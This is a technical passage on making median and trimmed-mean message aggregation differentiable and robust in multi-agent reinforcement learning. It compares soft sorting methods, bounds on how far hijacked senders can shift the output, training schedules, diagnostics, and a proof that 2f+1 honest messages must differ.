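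Paulus and colleagues make NeuralSort the default for medians because SoftSort still contains a hard sort and has kinks at ties. They also remove NeuralSort's kinks by replacing its absolute values with smooth versions. NeuralSort and SoftSort both have alternatives to the softmax that can set a distant sender's weight to exactly zero. That sender then also gets zero gradient, so the starvation problem returns for senders outside the window.

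Optimal transport sorts values by matching them to anchor points. Each of the $n$ values holds $1/n$ of the total mass, and the method moves this mass to $n$ evenly spaced anchors while minimizing the mass-weighted sum of squared distances. This sends the smallest value to the lowest anchor, the next to the second, and so on. A penalty on concentrated plans, with strength set by the temperature, spreads each value's mass over several anchors. With an entropy penalty, the usual solver alternately rescales the plan's rows and columns until both have the required sums. A median needs only four anchors, since the method can group most of the values on either side of the middle. However, Geisler and colleagues found a coordinate-wise median of this kind too slow to repeat throughout a graph network.

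A permutahedron projection softens the sorted values directly. The permutahedron of a list is the set of all weighted averages of its reorderings, and the projection finds the point in this set nearest to $(1,2,\dots,n)/T$. If neighbouring sorted values are less than $1/T$ apart, the projection returns the exact sorted list, and the median's whole gradient goes to one sender. Where a gap is wider, it pools the values on either side and replaces them with values spaced $1/T$ apart that have the same average. Pooled senders share the gradient equally. The method is fast, but it gives no smoothing when honest senders are close together.

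Sorting networks order a list by a fixed sequence of comparisons between two positions, swapping the values if they are in the wrong order. The soft version swaps them partially. With a smooth step function $H_T$ that rises from 0 to 1, it replaces values $a$ and $b$ with

$$\min{}_T = \sigma b + (1-\sigma)a, \qquad \max{}_T = \sigma a + (1-\sigma)b, \qquad \sigma = H_T(a-b)$$

Gradients flow through every partial swap, so senders that are close in value share the gradient and distant ones hardly do.

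### Rules defined as minimisers

The mean minimises the sum of squared distances to the senders' values, and the median minimises the sum of absolute distances. A penalty $\rho$ between the two gives a compromise:

$$y = \arg\min_z \sum_{i=1}^{n} \rho(z-x_i)$$

Usually there is no formula for $y$, so a solver finds it in a few steps. Backpropagation does not have to go through those steps. At the minimum the slopes cancel, so $\sum_i \rho'(y-x_i)=0$. This remains true when one sender's value changes, and differentiating both sides gives

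$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i} = \frac{\rho''(y-x_i)}{\sum_j \rho''(y-x_j)}$$

Each sender's gradient is its penalty's curvature at the solution, divided by the total curvature. This is called implicit differentiation.

For squared distance the curvature is the same everywhere, so every sender gets $1/n$. The formula fails for absolute distance because the penalty is straight on both sides of zero. Its curvature is zero for every sender except the middle one, where the penalty has a corner and the curvature is undefined, so the formula cannot give the middle sender its correct value of 1. With an even number of values, any point between the middle two minimises the sum, and the formula gives zero divided by zero.

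The pseudo-Huber penalty rounds off the corner:

$$\rho(u) = T^2\left(\sqrt{1+(u/T)^2}-1\right), \qquad \rho''(u) = \left(1+(u/T)^2\right)^{-3/2}$$

It behaves like squared distance near zero and like absolute distance far from it. On the five values at temperature 0.2, the output is 0.53 and the gradients are 0.036, 0.278, 0.465, 0.222 and 0.0003. At temperature 2, the output is 0.81 and the sender at 3.0 gets a gradient of 0.076. The curvature is always positive, so no sender gets a negative gradient.

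LapSum, which Struski, Bednarczyk and colleagues (2025), in *LapSum*, present as a soft sort, belongs here too. It places a Laplace distribution, a bell with a sharp peak and exponential tails, around each value, and adds up the cumulative distribution functions $F$. The soft median is the point $b$ where this sum reaches half the number of senders:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} F\left(\frac{b-x_i}{T}\right) = \frac{n}{2}$$

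Subtracting $n/2$ from both sides turns this equation into the condition for a minimum, where the penalty has slope $F-\tfrac12$. A sender's gradient is therefore the height of its Laplace density at $b$, divided by the sum of all senders' heights. At temperature 0.2 the output is 0.54, with gradients of 0.059, 0.266, 0.439, 0.235 and about two millionths. These gradients are spread as evenly across senders as the Soft Median's weights. The Laplace distribution also gives a formula for $b$, so LapSum needs no iterative solver.

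The Welsch penalty, $\rho(u)=1-e^{-u^2/2T^2}$, levels off with distance, so distant senders have almost no effect on the output. Its curvature is negative beyond a distance of $T$, which brings back negative gradients. The sum of the penalties over senders can also have several minima, and the output may jump from one to another as the messages change. The total curvature can come close to zero just before such a jump, which makes the gradients explode.

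### Sending one value to infinity

In a test of robustness at a fixed temperature, an attacker increases the last of the five values without limit.

| Rule | Output, $T=0.2$ | Output, $T=2$ | $T=2$, last value sent to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard median | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Soft Median, SoftSort | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| Soft Medoid, NeuralSort | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Pseudo-Huber | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
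| LapSum | 0.54 | 0.80 | 1.01 |
| Permutahedron projection | 0.50 | 0.90 | unbounded |

With the Soft Median and Soft Medoid, an outlier's weight shrinks exponentially with its distance while its value grows only linearly, so its contribution goes to zero. Geisler and colleagues proved that the Soft Medoid has the same breakdown point as the median at any finite temperature $T$. In their proof sketch, all $h$ honest points are at the origin and all $b$ bad points are at distance $p$. The ratio of a bad point's weight to an honest point's is $e^{-(h-b)p/T}$, which goes to zero as $p$ grows if the honest points are in the majority. They later proved the same breakdown point for the Soft Median.

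The Soft Median keeps the same breakdown point at "any finite temperature", which is a strength, but it also means the breakdown point doesn't show how far an attacker can move the output. Suppose four honest senders send the same value and a fifth is hostile. The attacker moves the output most by sending a value about $1.1T$ away from theirs, which shifts it by $0.085T$. That is 0.17 at temperature 2 but 8.5 at temperature 100. A moderately wrong value does more damage than an absurd one, so tests that use only huge outliers will make the rule look safer than it is.

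Pseudo-Huber and LapSum also stay bounded, but a distant outlier's effect on the output levels off at a constant instead of fading. In the same example, an attacker can move LapSum's output by at most $0.29T$, by sending a value as far away as possible. Sorting networks and optimal transport also pass the test. A sorting network swaps a huge value almost completely at every comparison, so the value ends up in the top position. Optimal transport sends nearly all of the huge value's mass to the top anchor.

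A single bad sender can break the permutahedron projection at any fixed temperature. At temperature 1, the soft median is exactly 0.5 when the last sender's value is 3. When that value is 10, the gap is so wide that the projection pools all five senders and returns their mean, 2.34. From there the output rises with the outlier without bound.

The Welsch penalty works with one outlier but can fail when two attackers cooperate. Suppose the honest values are 0, 10 and 20, the temperature is 1, and two attackers both send 1,000. The total penalty is lowest at 1,000, because that is the only value two senders share, while the median is 20. Penalties of this kind are safe only if the honest messages are close together compared with the temperature.

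All these results depend on the size of the messages relative to the temperature. Shrinking every message tenfold has the same effect on the weights as raising the temperature tenfold. Training the encoders can therefore change the effective temperature. If the mean works better on the clean task, training can shrink the messages until the rule is nearly a mean, and the receiver's first layer can scale the result back up.

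The obvious remedy is to standardise the values first, which SoftJAX and SoftTorch can do. They subtract the mean, divide by the standard deviation, and squash the result into the range from 0 to 1 with a logistic function, then reverse these steps after the soft operation. But an attacker can easily distort the mean and standard deviation. If one of five values goes to infinity, its standardised value approaches 2 and those of the four honest values approach −0.5. The logistic function maps these to about 0.88 and 0.38, so the honest values end up squeezed together.

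After scaling, the honest values are too close together for the rule to separate, so it averages them. The outlier's scaled distance also stops growing, so with a softmax its weight stops shrinking. When the library reverses the scaling, the error grows with the outlier. For SoftSort at temperature 0.1, an outlier of 1,000 moves the output by about 1.4, and an outlier of a million moves it by about 1,400. NeuralSort's error is far smaller at that temperature but still unbounded.

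The variants that set distant weights to exactly zero close the leak at low temperatures. It is safer to subtract the median from each message and divide the result by a small constant plus the messages' median distance from the median. A minority of senders cannot move the median or the median distance arbitrarily far, and shrinking the messages would no longer change the effective temperature much.

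### The criticism that these rules are biased

A bounded error can still be large if many senders are bad. Hou, Feng and colleagues (2023) argue in *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation* that the Soft Median and several other defences are all versions of one estimator that penalises absolute distance, and that they share its bias. This penalty has the same slope at every distance, so each additional bad sender adds an equal pull. If the honest values in a large team follow a normal distribution and a fifth of the team sends huge values, the median lands 0.32 standard deviations above the honest centre. If two fifths do, it lands 0.97 above.

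This fits the hard median, pseudo-Huber and LapSum exactly. It fits the Soft Median less well, because distant values have almost no weight in its average. But the Soft Median measures distance from a hard median, which moves as the number of bad senders grows.

The proposed remedy is the minimax concave penalty, which follows absolute distance near zero and becomes constant at a threshold $\gamma$:

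$$\rho(u) = \begin{cases} |u| - \dfrac{u^2}{2\gamma} & |u| < \gamma \\[4pt] \gamma/2 & |u| \ge \gamma \end{cases}$$

Hou and colleagues built it into a graph network that repeatedly averages neighbours with weights $\max(0,\,1/|u|-1/\gamma)$, so any neighbour whose distance $|u|$ exceeds $\gamma$ gets zero weight. They then attacked each model directly on Cora ML, targeting particular nodes. The budget is the number of links the attacker may change, as a share of the target's existing links.

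| Model | No attack | 50% | 100% | 150% | 200% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary graph network | 82.7% | 12.0% | 2.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Soft Median | 80.0% | 62.7% | 46.7% | 8.0% | 8.7% |
| Minimax concave penalty | 84.0% | 72.7% | 70.7% | 69.3% | 69.3% |
| Network that ignores links | 72.6% | 72.6% | 72.6% | 72.6% | 72.6% |

The differences at 50% and 100% support the criticism, although each figure varies by about ten points between data splits. The collapse of the Soft Median at 150% is less surprising. If the attacker spends that budget on new links to the target, hostile neighbours outnumber the original ones, and no rule that follows the majority can work. The new network does not collapse because it also keeps a term for the node's own features. Its accuracy at 150% is close to that of the network that uses no links, so it is probably relying mostly on those features.

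The penalty has a serious drawback for a team that has to learn its messages. An honest sender further than $\gamma$ from the others has no influence and gets no gradient, just as under a hard rule. Implicit differentiation doesn't help, because the penalty has a corner at zero and doesn't curve upwards anywhere else. The penalty is therefore better suited to a team whose honest messages already agree than to one that still has to find a common code.

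### Building a soft trimmed mean

There are two ways to soften a trimmed mean. One averages the soft sorted values $\tilde{x}_{(r)}$ that survive the trimming:

$$\frac{1}{n-2k}\sum_{r=k+1}^{n-k}\tilde{x}_{(r)}$$

SoftSort at temperature 0.2 gives 0.43, 0.48 and 0.60 for the middle three of the five values. They average 0.50, compared with 0.53 for the hard trimmed mean. If at most $k$ senders are bad, this soft trimmed mean stays bounded with SoftSort, NeuralSort and LapSum. The permutahedron projection still has the weakness described earlier.

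The other way computes a soft rank for each sender and gives weight to those with ranks in the middle:

$$R_i = \tfrac12 + \sum_{j=1}^{n} H_T(x_i-x_j), \qquad v_i = g(R_i-k-\tfrac12)\;g(n-k+\tfrac12-R_i)$$

Here $g$ is another smooth step from 0 to 1. The output is the average of the values, weighted by $v_i$. With $n=5$ and $k=1$, ranks 2 to 4 get full weight.

In this version, a sender's rank cannot exceed $n$, so an outlier's weight stops falling once it has the top rank. With a logistic step at temperature 0.1, that weight is about 0.007, so a value of 1,000 moves the output by about 2, and larger values move it further without limit. For extreme senders to have no influence, the step function $g$ must reach exactly zero within half a rank, as a piecewise linear function can. Those senders then get no gradient except through their effect on other senders' ranks, which fades with distance.

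### Why quadratic cost hardly matters for ten senders

Speed is a major concern in papers on soft sorting because the methods are meant for long lists. Paulus and colleagues timed a forward and backward pass on an Nvidia RTX 3060, a consumer graphics card. For 4,096 values, a sorting network took 1.0 millisecond, about 3.8 times as long as a hard sort. SoftSort took 16 milliseconds and NeuralSort took 37. Optimal transport was among the slowest methods, while the permutahedron projection used the least memory.

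SoftSort and NeuralSort are slow on 4,096 values because a full sort compares every value with every other, which makes 16.8 million pairs. Ten senders make only 100 pairs, so even a batch of 1,000 situations with 64-coordinate messages needs 6.4 million comparisons, fewer than one sort of 4,096 values. For small teams, the choice should therefore depend on robustness and gradients rather than speed. Optimal transport with four anchors avoids comparing every pair, and each step of its solver takes time proportional to the number of senders, but the solver needs many steps.

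Computation time becomes a concern when many receivers each combine many messages. In the 2020 graph experiments on Cora ML, a training epoch took 41 milliseconds with the Soft Medoid, compared with 5 for an ordinary graph network. The Soft Median was appealing partly because its computation grows only linearly with the number of neighbours if messages are short.

The same temperature can spread the weight by different amounts in different methods, so Paulus and colleagues recommend comparing methods by the entropy of their weights divided by its maximum, $\log n$. This ratio is 0 when one sender has all the weight and 1 when all senders have equal weight. For the Soft Median on the five values, it is 0.74 at temperature 0.2 and 0.96 at temperature 2.

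The table assumes a fixed temperature and no standardising by the mean and standard deviation. The costs are for one coordinate.

| Rule | Effect of one value sent to infinity | Gradients | Cost for $n$ senders | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Median, SoftSort | vanishes | concentrated on the middle sender; negative far out | $n \log n$ | teams with a shared encoder |
| Soft Medoid, NeuralSort | vanishes | similar, without kinks at ties if the distances are smooth | $n^2$ | small teams whose messages often tie |
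| LapSum | limited, but never fades | always positive | $n \log n$ | separate encoders that may drift apart |
| Pseudo-Huber | limited, but never fades | always positive, with the slowest decay | $n$ per solver step | separate encoders on very different scales |
| Sorting network | vanishes | shared among senders close in value | $n \log^2 n$ | large teams |
| Optimal transport | vanishes | shared among senders close in value | $n$ per solver step | rarely worth its many solver steps for a median |
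| Welsch, minimax concave | vanishes, but cooperating attackers can win | negative or zero far out | $n$ per solver step | honest messages that already agree |
| Permutahedron projection | unbounded | all to one sender, or equal within a pool | $n \log n$ | tasks without attackers |

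## Running the training and spotting failure

Training through a median or trimmed mean involves several decisions besides the choice of gradient, such as how much to trim and how fast to lower the temperature. The outline below lists them in order. A short argument proves the steps marked "proved". Experiments, mostly in other kinds of network, support those marked "tested". Steps marked "reasoned" follow from how the rules work but still need testing. The critic, a network that estimates future reward, is needed only during training.

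```text
f = the most bad senders the team must survive
k = f, which requires n > 2f                              # proved
start all encoders with outputs on a common scale         # reasoned
ratio = 10, so that most senders count about equally      # tested
repeat until ratio reaches 0.1:
    run new episodes instead of replaying old ones        # tested
    leave out a few senders at random                     # reasoned
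    S = typical distance of a message from the median
    T = ratio * S, with no gradient through T             # reasoned
    combine the messages with the smooth rule at T
    update the encoders, the policies and the critic
    lower ratio if the critic's loss is small             # reasoned
switch to the rule the team will use, and keep training   # tested
evaluate with that rule, with and without attackers       # reasoned
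```

Senders' messages need a common scale because a sender whose values spread much more widely than the others' gets little gradient. Foerster and colleagues found that normalising incoming messages made training better and more stable. A single shared normaliser would not correct unequal spreads, because it rescales all senders alike and leaves their ranks unchanged. If senders have separate encoders, each encoder needs its own normaliser, with its statistics frozen after training.

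### Choosing how much to trim

Setting $k=f$ keeps the output of a trimmed mean within the range of the honest values when at most $f$ of the $n$ values are bad. In that case, the value at rank $f+1$ is at least the smallest honest value, the value at rank $n-f$ is at most the largest, and the trimmed mean averages exactly the ranks from $f+1$ to $n-f$. *Median Temporal Ensembling* (2026) applies the same rank argument to a robot that takes the median of several overlapping predictions of its next action. A smaller $k$ may let an extreme value into the average, while a larger $k$ gives the same guarantee but concentrates the gradient on fewer senders.

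The number $f$ should be close to the worst case, not the average. Suppose each of ten senders has an independent 10% chance of being hijacked. On average one is bad, but the chance of more than one is 26%. With $k=3$, the chance of more than three bad senders is only 1.3%, but the variance of a sender's derivative is six times what it is at $k=1$. Assuming independence is optimistic, since an attacker who can break into one agent can probably break into others that run the same software.

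Keeping the median within the range of the honest predictions was enough for the robot to complete one task in 95.5% of 200 trials, even when an attacker replaced three predictions with the values that moved the median furthest. This may not carry over to teammates' messages, which may differ more than a robot's predictions of one action. The attack also did more harm when it pushed the median the same way at successive steps than when it made each step's shift as large as possible. An evaluation should therefore include small, persistent pushes as well as extremely large values.

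### Small and changing teams

With two senders, the median and trimmed mean both equal the mean and offer no protection. With three or four, the only possible trim is $k=1$, which gives the median. The trimmed mean can differ from both the mean and the median only with five or more senders.

These numbers exclude the receiver, so in a team of three each agent receives only two messages. With two messages, PyTorch's *torch.median* returns the smaller value, which an attacker can push down without limit. The receiver can get some protection by encoding its own observation and adding the result as a third message. If one teammate is bad, the median then lies between the receiver's own value and the honest teammate's.

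A lost message changes which rank the rule selects. The five values used earlier, 0.1, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 3.0, have a median of 0.5. It becomes 0.6 if the lowest value is lost and 0.45 if the highest is. Training leaves out senders at random so that the receiver's policy learns to handle these shifts.

Code that fills a missing message with zeros causes a larger error, because each zero is treated as a real message. If the two senders with the highest values drop out, the median of the remaining three is 0.4, but with two zeros added it is 0.1. A learned gate causes the same error if it multiplies a sender's message by zero when the sender has nothing to report. The receiver should instead remove the missing senders and count how many are left. It also needs a fallback when $n \le 2k$, because trimming would then leave nothing to average.

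If too many honest messages are lost, no fallback can restore the guarantee. The median of five messages can tolerate two bad senders, but if an honest sender's radio fails, two of the remaining four are bad and can move the median arbitrarily far. An attacker who can jam honest messages therefore needs to hijack fewer agents, and the choice of $f$ should allow for that.

### Starting near the mean and cooling

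At a low temperature, the sender in the middle gets nearly all the gradient, and at the start of training random initial weights determine who that is. *SCAN* (2026) describes the same problem in a network that uses a softmax to select input features. If the temperature starts low, the initial weights largely fix the selection, and later training has difficulty correcting it. The remedy there is to start high and cool exponentially over the first $E$ epochs:

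$$T(e) = T_0\left(\frac{T_{\text{end}}}{T_0}\right)^{\min(e/E,\,1)}$$

The gains from cooling can be modest. *Differentiable Systematic Resampling for Variational Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) compared a fixed temperature of 0.1 with linear cooling from 1.0 to 0.1, in a model that tracks a chaotic system by repeatedly resampling a set of guesses. Cooling reduced the error by about 9% and lowered the standard deviation over ten runs from 0.28 to 0.10 decibels. *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026) reports that its relaxed selection needs careful temperature scheduling and that gradual cooling kept training reliable.

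A fixed temperature can work too. In *Stochastic Optimization of Sorting Networks via Continuous Relaxations*, Grover, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained a network through a soft median, one of the closest tests available. The network saw several images of four-digit numbers and had to predict the median number, with no label for any single image. With five images, its squared error was 45.5, compared with 356.8 for always guessing the midpoint of the range. A network trained with soft sorting by a form of optimal transport learned almost nothing, with an error of 343.6. Grover and colleagues chose the temperature using validation data and found that higher temperatures gave less noisy gradients.

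That experiment was easier than training a team in two ways. All the images went through the same encoder, and one copy of the network produced the scores for sorting while another produced the values to be averaged. In a team, the value of a sender's message determines both its rank and its contribution to the result.

The effect of the temperature $T$ depends on how large it is relative to the spread of the messages. A robust measure of that spread is $S$, the median distance from the median, which is 0.2 for the five values. Temperatures of 0.2 and 2 therefore give ratios $T/S$ of 1 and 10. At a ratio of 10, the Soft Median gives the four closest senders between 21% and 25% of the weight each and the outlier at 3.0 only 7%. At a ratio of 0.1, the middle sender gets 99%. If $T$ is set to a fixed multiple of $S$, shrinking the messages no longer brings the rule closer to a mean.

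$S$ should be an average over many situations, because honest senders may agree exactly in any one of them, which would make $T$ zero. If the team will use the smooth rule after training, $T$ should be frozen so that attackers cannot influence it. The shape of the cooling schedule also matters. Exponential cooling that lowers the ratio from 10 to 0.1 spends half its time above 1, while linear cooling spends 91% of its time there and then passes quickly through the range where the rule starts to select.

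A team can also start from the mean without any temperature, by blending the mean with the hard rule:

$$c = (1-\lambda)\,\text{mean} + \lambda\,\text{median}$$

As $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1, every sender keeps a derivative of at least $(1-\lambda)/n$. This derivative is never negative, so unlike the Soft Median, the blend doesn't push distant senders the wrong way. *Beyond Weighted Summation* (2026) found that a similar blend stabilised training in image classifiers whose neurons combined their inputs in unusual ways. Those classifiers learned the blend during training, which would be unsafe for a team because nothing in training without attackers pushes $\lambda$ all the way to 1. At $\lambda = 0.9$, a single value of 1,000 among five senders still shifts the output by about 20.

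### Using the hard rule forwards and a smooth one backwards

The straight-through estimator gives the receiver the hard rule's output but sends back the smooth rule's gradient. In code, it takes one line:

$$c = \operatorname{sg}\big(A(m)\big) + A_T(m) - \operatorname{sg}\big(A_T(m)\big)$$

Here $A$ is the hard rule, $A_T$ is the smooth rule at temperature $T$, and $\operatorname{sg}$ is an operator that leaves a value unchanged but blocks its gradient. The two smooth terms cancel in the forward pass, and only the middle term has a gradient in the backward pass. Sender $i$ therefore receives

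$$\left.\frac{\partial L}{\partial c}\right|_{c=A(m)} \cdot \frac{\partial A_T}{\partial m_i}$$

The first factor comes from the hard output and the second from the smooth rule. *Unbiased Single-Queried Gradient for Combinatorial Objective* (2026) gives this mismatch as the reason the estimator is biased in general. *Soft-Di[M]O* (2025), which concerns image generation, bounds the estimator's difference from a fully smooth gradient by a constant times the average distance between the hard and smooth outputs. In the five-value example, that distance is 0.02 for the Soft Median at temperature 0.2 and 0.12 at temperature 2. It would be 0.44 if the backward pass used the mean.

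The straight-through estimator is usually applied to operations such as rounding to a bit, where the gradient is zero almost everywhere and even a biased substitute can help. A hard median already has a correct gradient, and the estimator replaces it with a biased one that reaches more senders. At temperature 2, for example, the sender at 0.7 gets a derivative of 0.22 even though a small change to its value would not affect the output. Over a batch, these errors may not cancel where the true gradient is zero, so training can drift away from a good solution. This is a reason to finish training with the hard rule's own gradient or with frozen encoders.

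The forward pass is robust whichever smooth rule supplies the gradient, so the backward pass can use a rule with a weak robustness guarantee. LapSum and pseudo-Huber, whose gradients are always positive, look like good choices.

*An In-Depth Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication Learning using Backpropagation* (Vanneste, Vanneste and colleagues, 2023) reports the most relevant experiments. The agents had to send bits instead of real numbers, and senders learned from the receivers' gradients. One method used smooth, noisy messages in training and rounded them only at evaluation. Another rounded them during training as well, but passed the gradient back as if it had not. A combined method added noise, rounded the result, and used the smooth function's gradient. The table gives average returns over five runs, where higher is better.

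| Task | Smooth with noise | Rounded without noise | Rounded with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five agents compare numbers (maximum 5) | 4.60 | 4.97 | 4.67 |
| Ten agents compare numbers, with bit errors (maximum 10) | 9.90 | 5.14 | 9.91 |
| One speaker guides several listeners (about −30 without messages) | −29.3 | −26.8 | −19.5 |

Using the deployed form of the message during training helped most in the last task, where smooth training did barely better than no communication. On a task with one speaker and one listener, smooth training did better, scoring −22.3 against −30.0 for the combined method, though a stronger learning algorithm removed the difference. The bit-error results are a clearer warning, because without noise in training the agents never found a code that could survive a flipped bit and did no better than guessing. Vanneste and colleagues suggest that noise helps agents explore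 possible codes. These results concern rounding rather than medians, but the agents did use each other's gradients to learn to communicate.

Evidence from other fields also mostly favours a hard forward pass. *GeoMotionGPT* (2026) turns human movement into a sequence of codes, and without the straight-through estimator its final validation loss rose from 0.36 to 0.99, with 323 of 512 codes unused. *Bridging Discrete and Backpropagation* (2023) found that some straight-through estimators work best at temperatures of 1 or below and others at 1 or above, and that lowering the temperature does not reduce bias in all of them.

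Paulus and colleagues describe a pitfall that arises when two straight-through functions are multiplied. Suppose a receiver multiplies the aggregated message $c$ by a gate $g$ that is either 0 or 1 and determines whether to listen. If each has its own straight-through estimator, the product rule gives

$$\nabla(cg) = g\,\nabla c_T + c\,\nabla g_T$$

The hard values $g$ and $c$ now multiply the smooth gradients. When the gate is closed, no gradient reaches any sender, and when the median is 0, none reaches the gate. If both are 0, neither can learn from that situation. The remedy is to apply the estimator once, to the whole product:

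$$z = \operatorname{sg}(cg) + c_T g_T - \operatorname{sg}(c_T g_T)$$

If the smooth values are $c_T = 0.1$ and $g_T = 0.3$, the gradient becomes $0.3\,\nabla c_T + 0.1\,\nabla g_T$, and both can be trained. This requires computing everything inside the product twice. An ordinary sigmoid gate causes less trouble because it never closes completely.

Paulus and colleagues also recommend gradient clipping at low temperatures $T$. Clipping matters most for rules that give each whole message a single weight, because two very different messages can be equally far from the median. A tiny change then shifts most of the weight from one to the other, with a gradient that grows as $1/T$.

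### What reinforcement learning adds

In supervised learning the receiver's error is usually exact for each example. In reinforcement learning it depends on a return that varies with luck and with everyone's actions. This noise multiplies the noise from the median's choice of sender. Suppose the receiver's gradient has a standard deviation $r$ times its average, and the return is independent of which of $n$ exchangeable senders is in the middle. With separate encoders, the ratio of standard deviation to average for one sender's gradient is

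$$r \;\text{ under the mean}, \qquad \sqrt{n(1+r^2)-1} \;\text{ under the median}$$

With five senders and $r=3$, the median raises the ratio from 3 to 7, so it needs about 5.4 times as many episodes to estimate the gradient equally precisely. A shared encoder avoids most of this increase because at least one sender passes back a gradient in every episode.

The encoders and policies also change together. A useful message earns a reward only if the receiver already interprets it correctly, and the meaning of a message shifts during training. For this reason, Foerster and colleagues stopped replaying old episodes in their trial-and-error method, and found the change essential. Cooling also changes what the receiver gets, even when no sender changes its message.

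Vanneste and colleagues handled a similar problem by tying the policies' learning rate to the critic's loss. The policies do not learn while the loss is above an upper threshold, and they learn at full speed once it falls below a lower one. The critic's loss could also control the temperature, so the rule becomes harder only after the critic has caught up. They did not test the learning-rate scaling separately, and the extension to temperature rests on reasoning alone.

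Communication can add variance to the policy gradient. Zhu, Dastani and Wang (2025), in *Reducing Variance Caused by Communication in Decentralized Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents whose critics exchange messages during training but whose policies never communicate. They proved that the policy gradient has at least as much variance in this setup as it does with one central critic that sees everything. The two kinds of critic agree on average, but the messages are random, so a communicating critic can give different estimates for the same histories and actions.

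Their remedy subtracts a baseline from the critic's estimate. With $h$ for the agent's history, $m$ for the messages it received, and $G$ for the squared length of the gradient of the log-probability of action $a$, the best baseline is

$$b^*(h,m) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_a[\,Q(h,a,m)\,G\,]}{\mathbb{E}_a[\,G\,]}$$

where $Q$ is the critic's estimate. Zhu and colleagues combined this with a penalty that keeps each policy close to the actions its critic rates highly. They tested both additions together on four StarCraft combat maps and two versions of Traffic Junction, in which cars must avoid colliding. The table shows how much the length of the gradient varied across eight runs, as a standard deviation in hundredths. The StarCraft columns give the number of units on each side.

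| Method | 11 v 1 | 8 v 9 | 5 v 6 | 6 v 8 | Junction, medium | Junction, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central critic (MAPPO) | 0.55 | 0.54 | 2.40 | 1.81 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Communicating critics (IPPO-Comm) | 0.57 | 0.82 | 2.14 | 1.57 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| The same with both additions | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Communicating critics (GAAC) | 1.76 | 1.09 | 0.64 | 6.28 | 1.11 | 0.67 |
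| The same with both additions | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.04 | <0.01 |

Adding the baseline and the penalty reduced the variation in all twelve comparisons, and win rates also improved, but the table does not separate the effects of the two additions. It also reports variation between independent runs, whereas the theorem concerns the noise in a single gradient estimate. This difference may be why IPPO-Comm varied more than the central critic on only three of the six maps.

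The result only partly carries over to a median team. If the encoders are deterministic, the same observations always produce the same messages, and this source of variance disappears. Adding noise to messages or leaving out senders at random brings it back. A baseline that depends on the aggregated message is still useful because it reduces the noise from returns, though it cannot change which sender the median selects. Subtracting it does not change the average gradient for the policy or the encoders, even with a straight-through estimator, because the message arrives before the receiver samples its action.

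### What to measure during training

A falling return doesn't identify what is wrong, but four measurements that take little compute narrow down the cause. The symptoms for the first three are inferred from the mechanism, and the thresholds are rough starting points for a team of five agents.

| Measurement | Healthy value | Warning sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each sender's share of the total absolute gradient | about 1/5 | near 0 for many updates | an encoder with an odd offset or scale |
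| How often the selected sender changes, on fixed situations, between checks | low, and falling | near 80% | updates so large that the ranks are almost random |
| Temperature divided by message spread | follows the schedule | rises when it should fall | encoders shrinking their messages to get closer to a mean |
| Return with the smooth rule minus return with the hard rule | near 0 by the end | large and positive | a receiver or code that depends on the smooth rule |

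If the senders share an encoder, gradient shares should be grouped by what the sender saw as well as by sender. The senders may have equal shares while a rare kind of observation gets almost none.

The switching rate has to be read alongside the gradient shares. The selected sender should vary between situations so that every encoder gets a gradient, but it should not keep changing within the same situation. If one sender supplies a coordinate in every situation, the switching rate will look good even though the other encoders learn nothing for that coordinate.

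A small spread among the senders' messages is good if the median still changes between situations, because the senders are then sending the same useful information. If the median hardly changes either, they are sending nothing. One way to check is to replace the aggregated message with its average over many situations, which should make a team that communicates perform worse.

The gap between the smooth and hard rules is the diagnostic with the best experimental support, though that support comes from networks of logic gates. In *Mind the Gap*, Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues (2025) trained such networks to classify images using smooth mixtures of gates, then replaced each mixture with its most heavily weighted gate. Accuracy fell by about 3%, and half the gates had never converged to a single choice. Adding noise and a straight-through estimator removed 98% of the gap. The estimator alone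 slowed learning slightly but made the gap smaller. Between 0.01 and 1, its temperature affected training speed more than final accuracy. Training took 440,000 steps to come within 1% of its best accuracy at temperature 0.25, 972,000 at 0.01 and 918,000 at 1, but the final accuracies were all between 54% and 58%. At temperature 2, accuracy fell to 48%.

A poor result with the hard rule can have several causes, which *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2026) separates for the same kind of network. The smooth network may not have finished training, the best smooth network may be better than any hard one, or converting the smooth network to a hard one may have worsened the result. For a team, training longer with the smooth rule tests the first explanation. To test the conversion, the experimenter can freeze the encoders and retrain only the receivers with the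 hard rule. This needs no gradient through the median, so starvation cannot interfere. If the receivers recover, they only needed to adjust to slightly different inputs. If they do not, the encoders have probably learned a code that works only when the receiver averages it, and will have to learn a different one.

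## Which messages can survive a median

Some information cannot pass safely from a team to a receiver, no matter how well the encoders are trained or which aggregation rule the receiver uses. Whether information can pass safely depends on how many honest messages change when the situation changes. With a median, the number that must change is usually higher than the minimum that applies to every rule.

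### Why 2f+1 messages must differ

Take two situations, A and B, that call for different actions. Suppose the receiver gets every message separately and knows all the encoders, but has no evidence of its own about which situation it is in. An attacker controls at most $f$ senders. The receiver can always tell A from B only if at least $2f+1$ senders have honest messages that differ between A and B.

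To see why, suppose at most $2f$ messages differ between situations A and B. Split their senders into two groups of at most $f$. In A, the attacker takes over the first group and sends what those senders would honestly send in B. In B, it takes over the second group and sends what those senders would honestly send in A. Either way, the receiver gets B's messages from the first group, A's messages from the second, and messages from everyone else that are the same in both situations. The receiver can't tell A from B, so even if it chooses at random, it is wrong at least half the time in one of them.

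With $f=1$, suppose only two senders know whether there is a target, and each is meant to send 1 if there is and 0 if there is not. If the receiver gets a 1 from the first and a 0 from the second, it cannot tell whether the second is hiding a target or the first has made one up. A third informed sender would guarantee a correct majority.

The limit is exact for a receiver that gets the separate messages, because it can count how many messages do not fit each possible situation. At most $f$ messages do not fit the true situation. If every other situation differs from the true one in at least $2f+1$ messages, then at least $f+1$ messages do not fit each of the others, so the true situation has the fewest mismatches.

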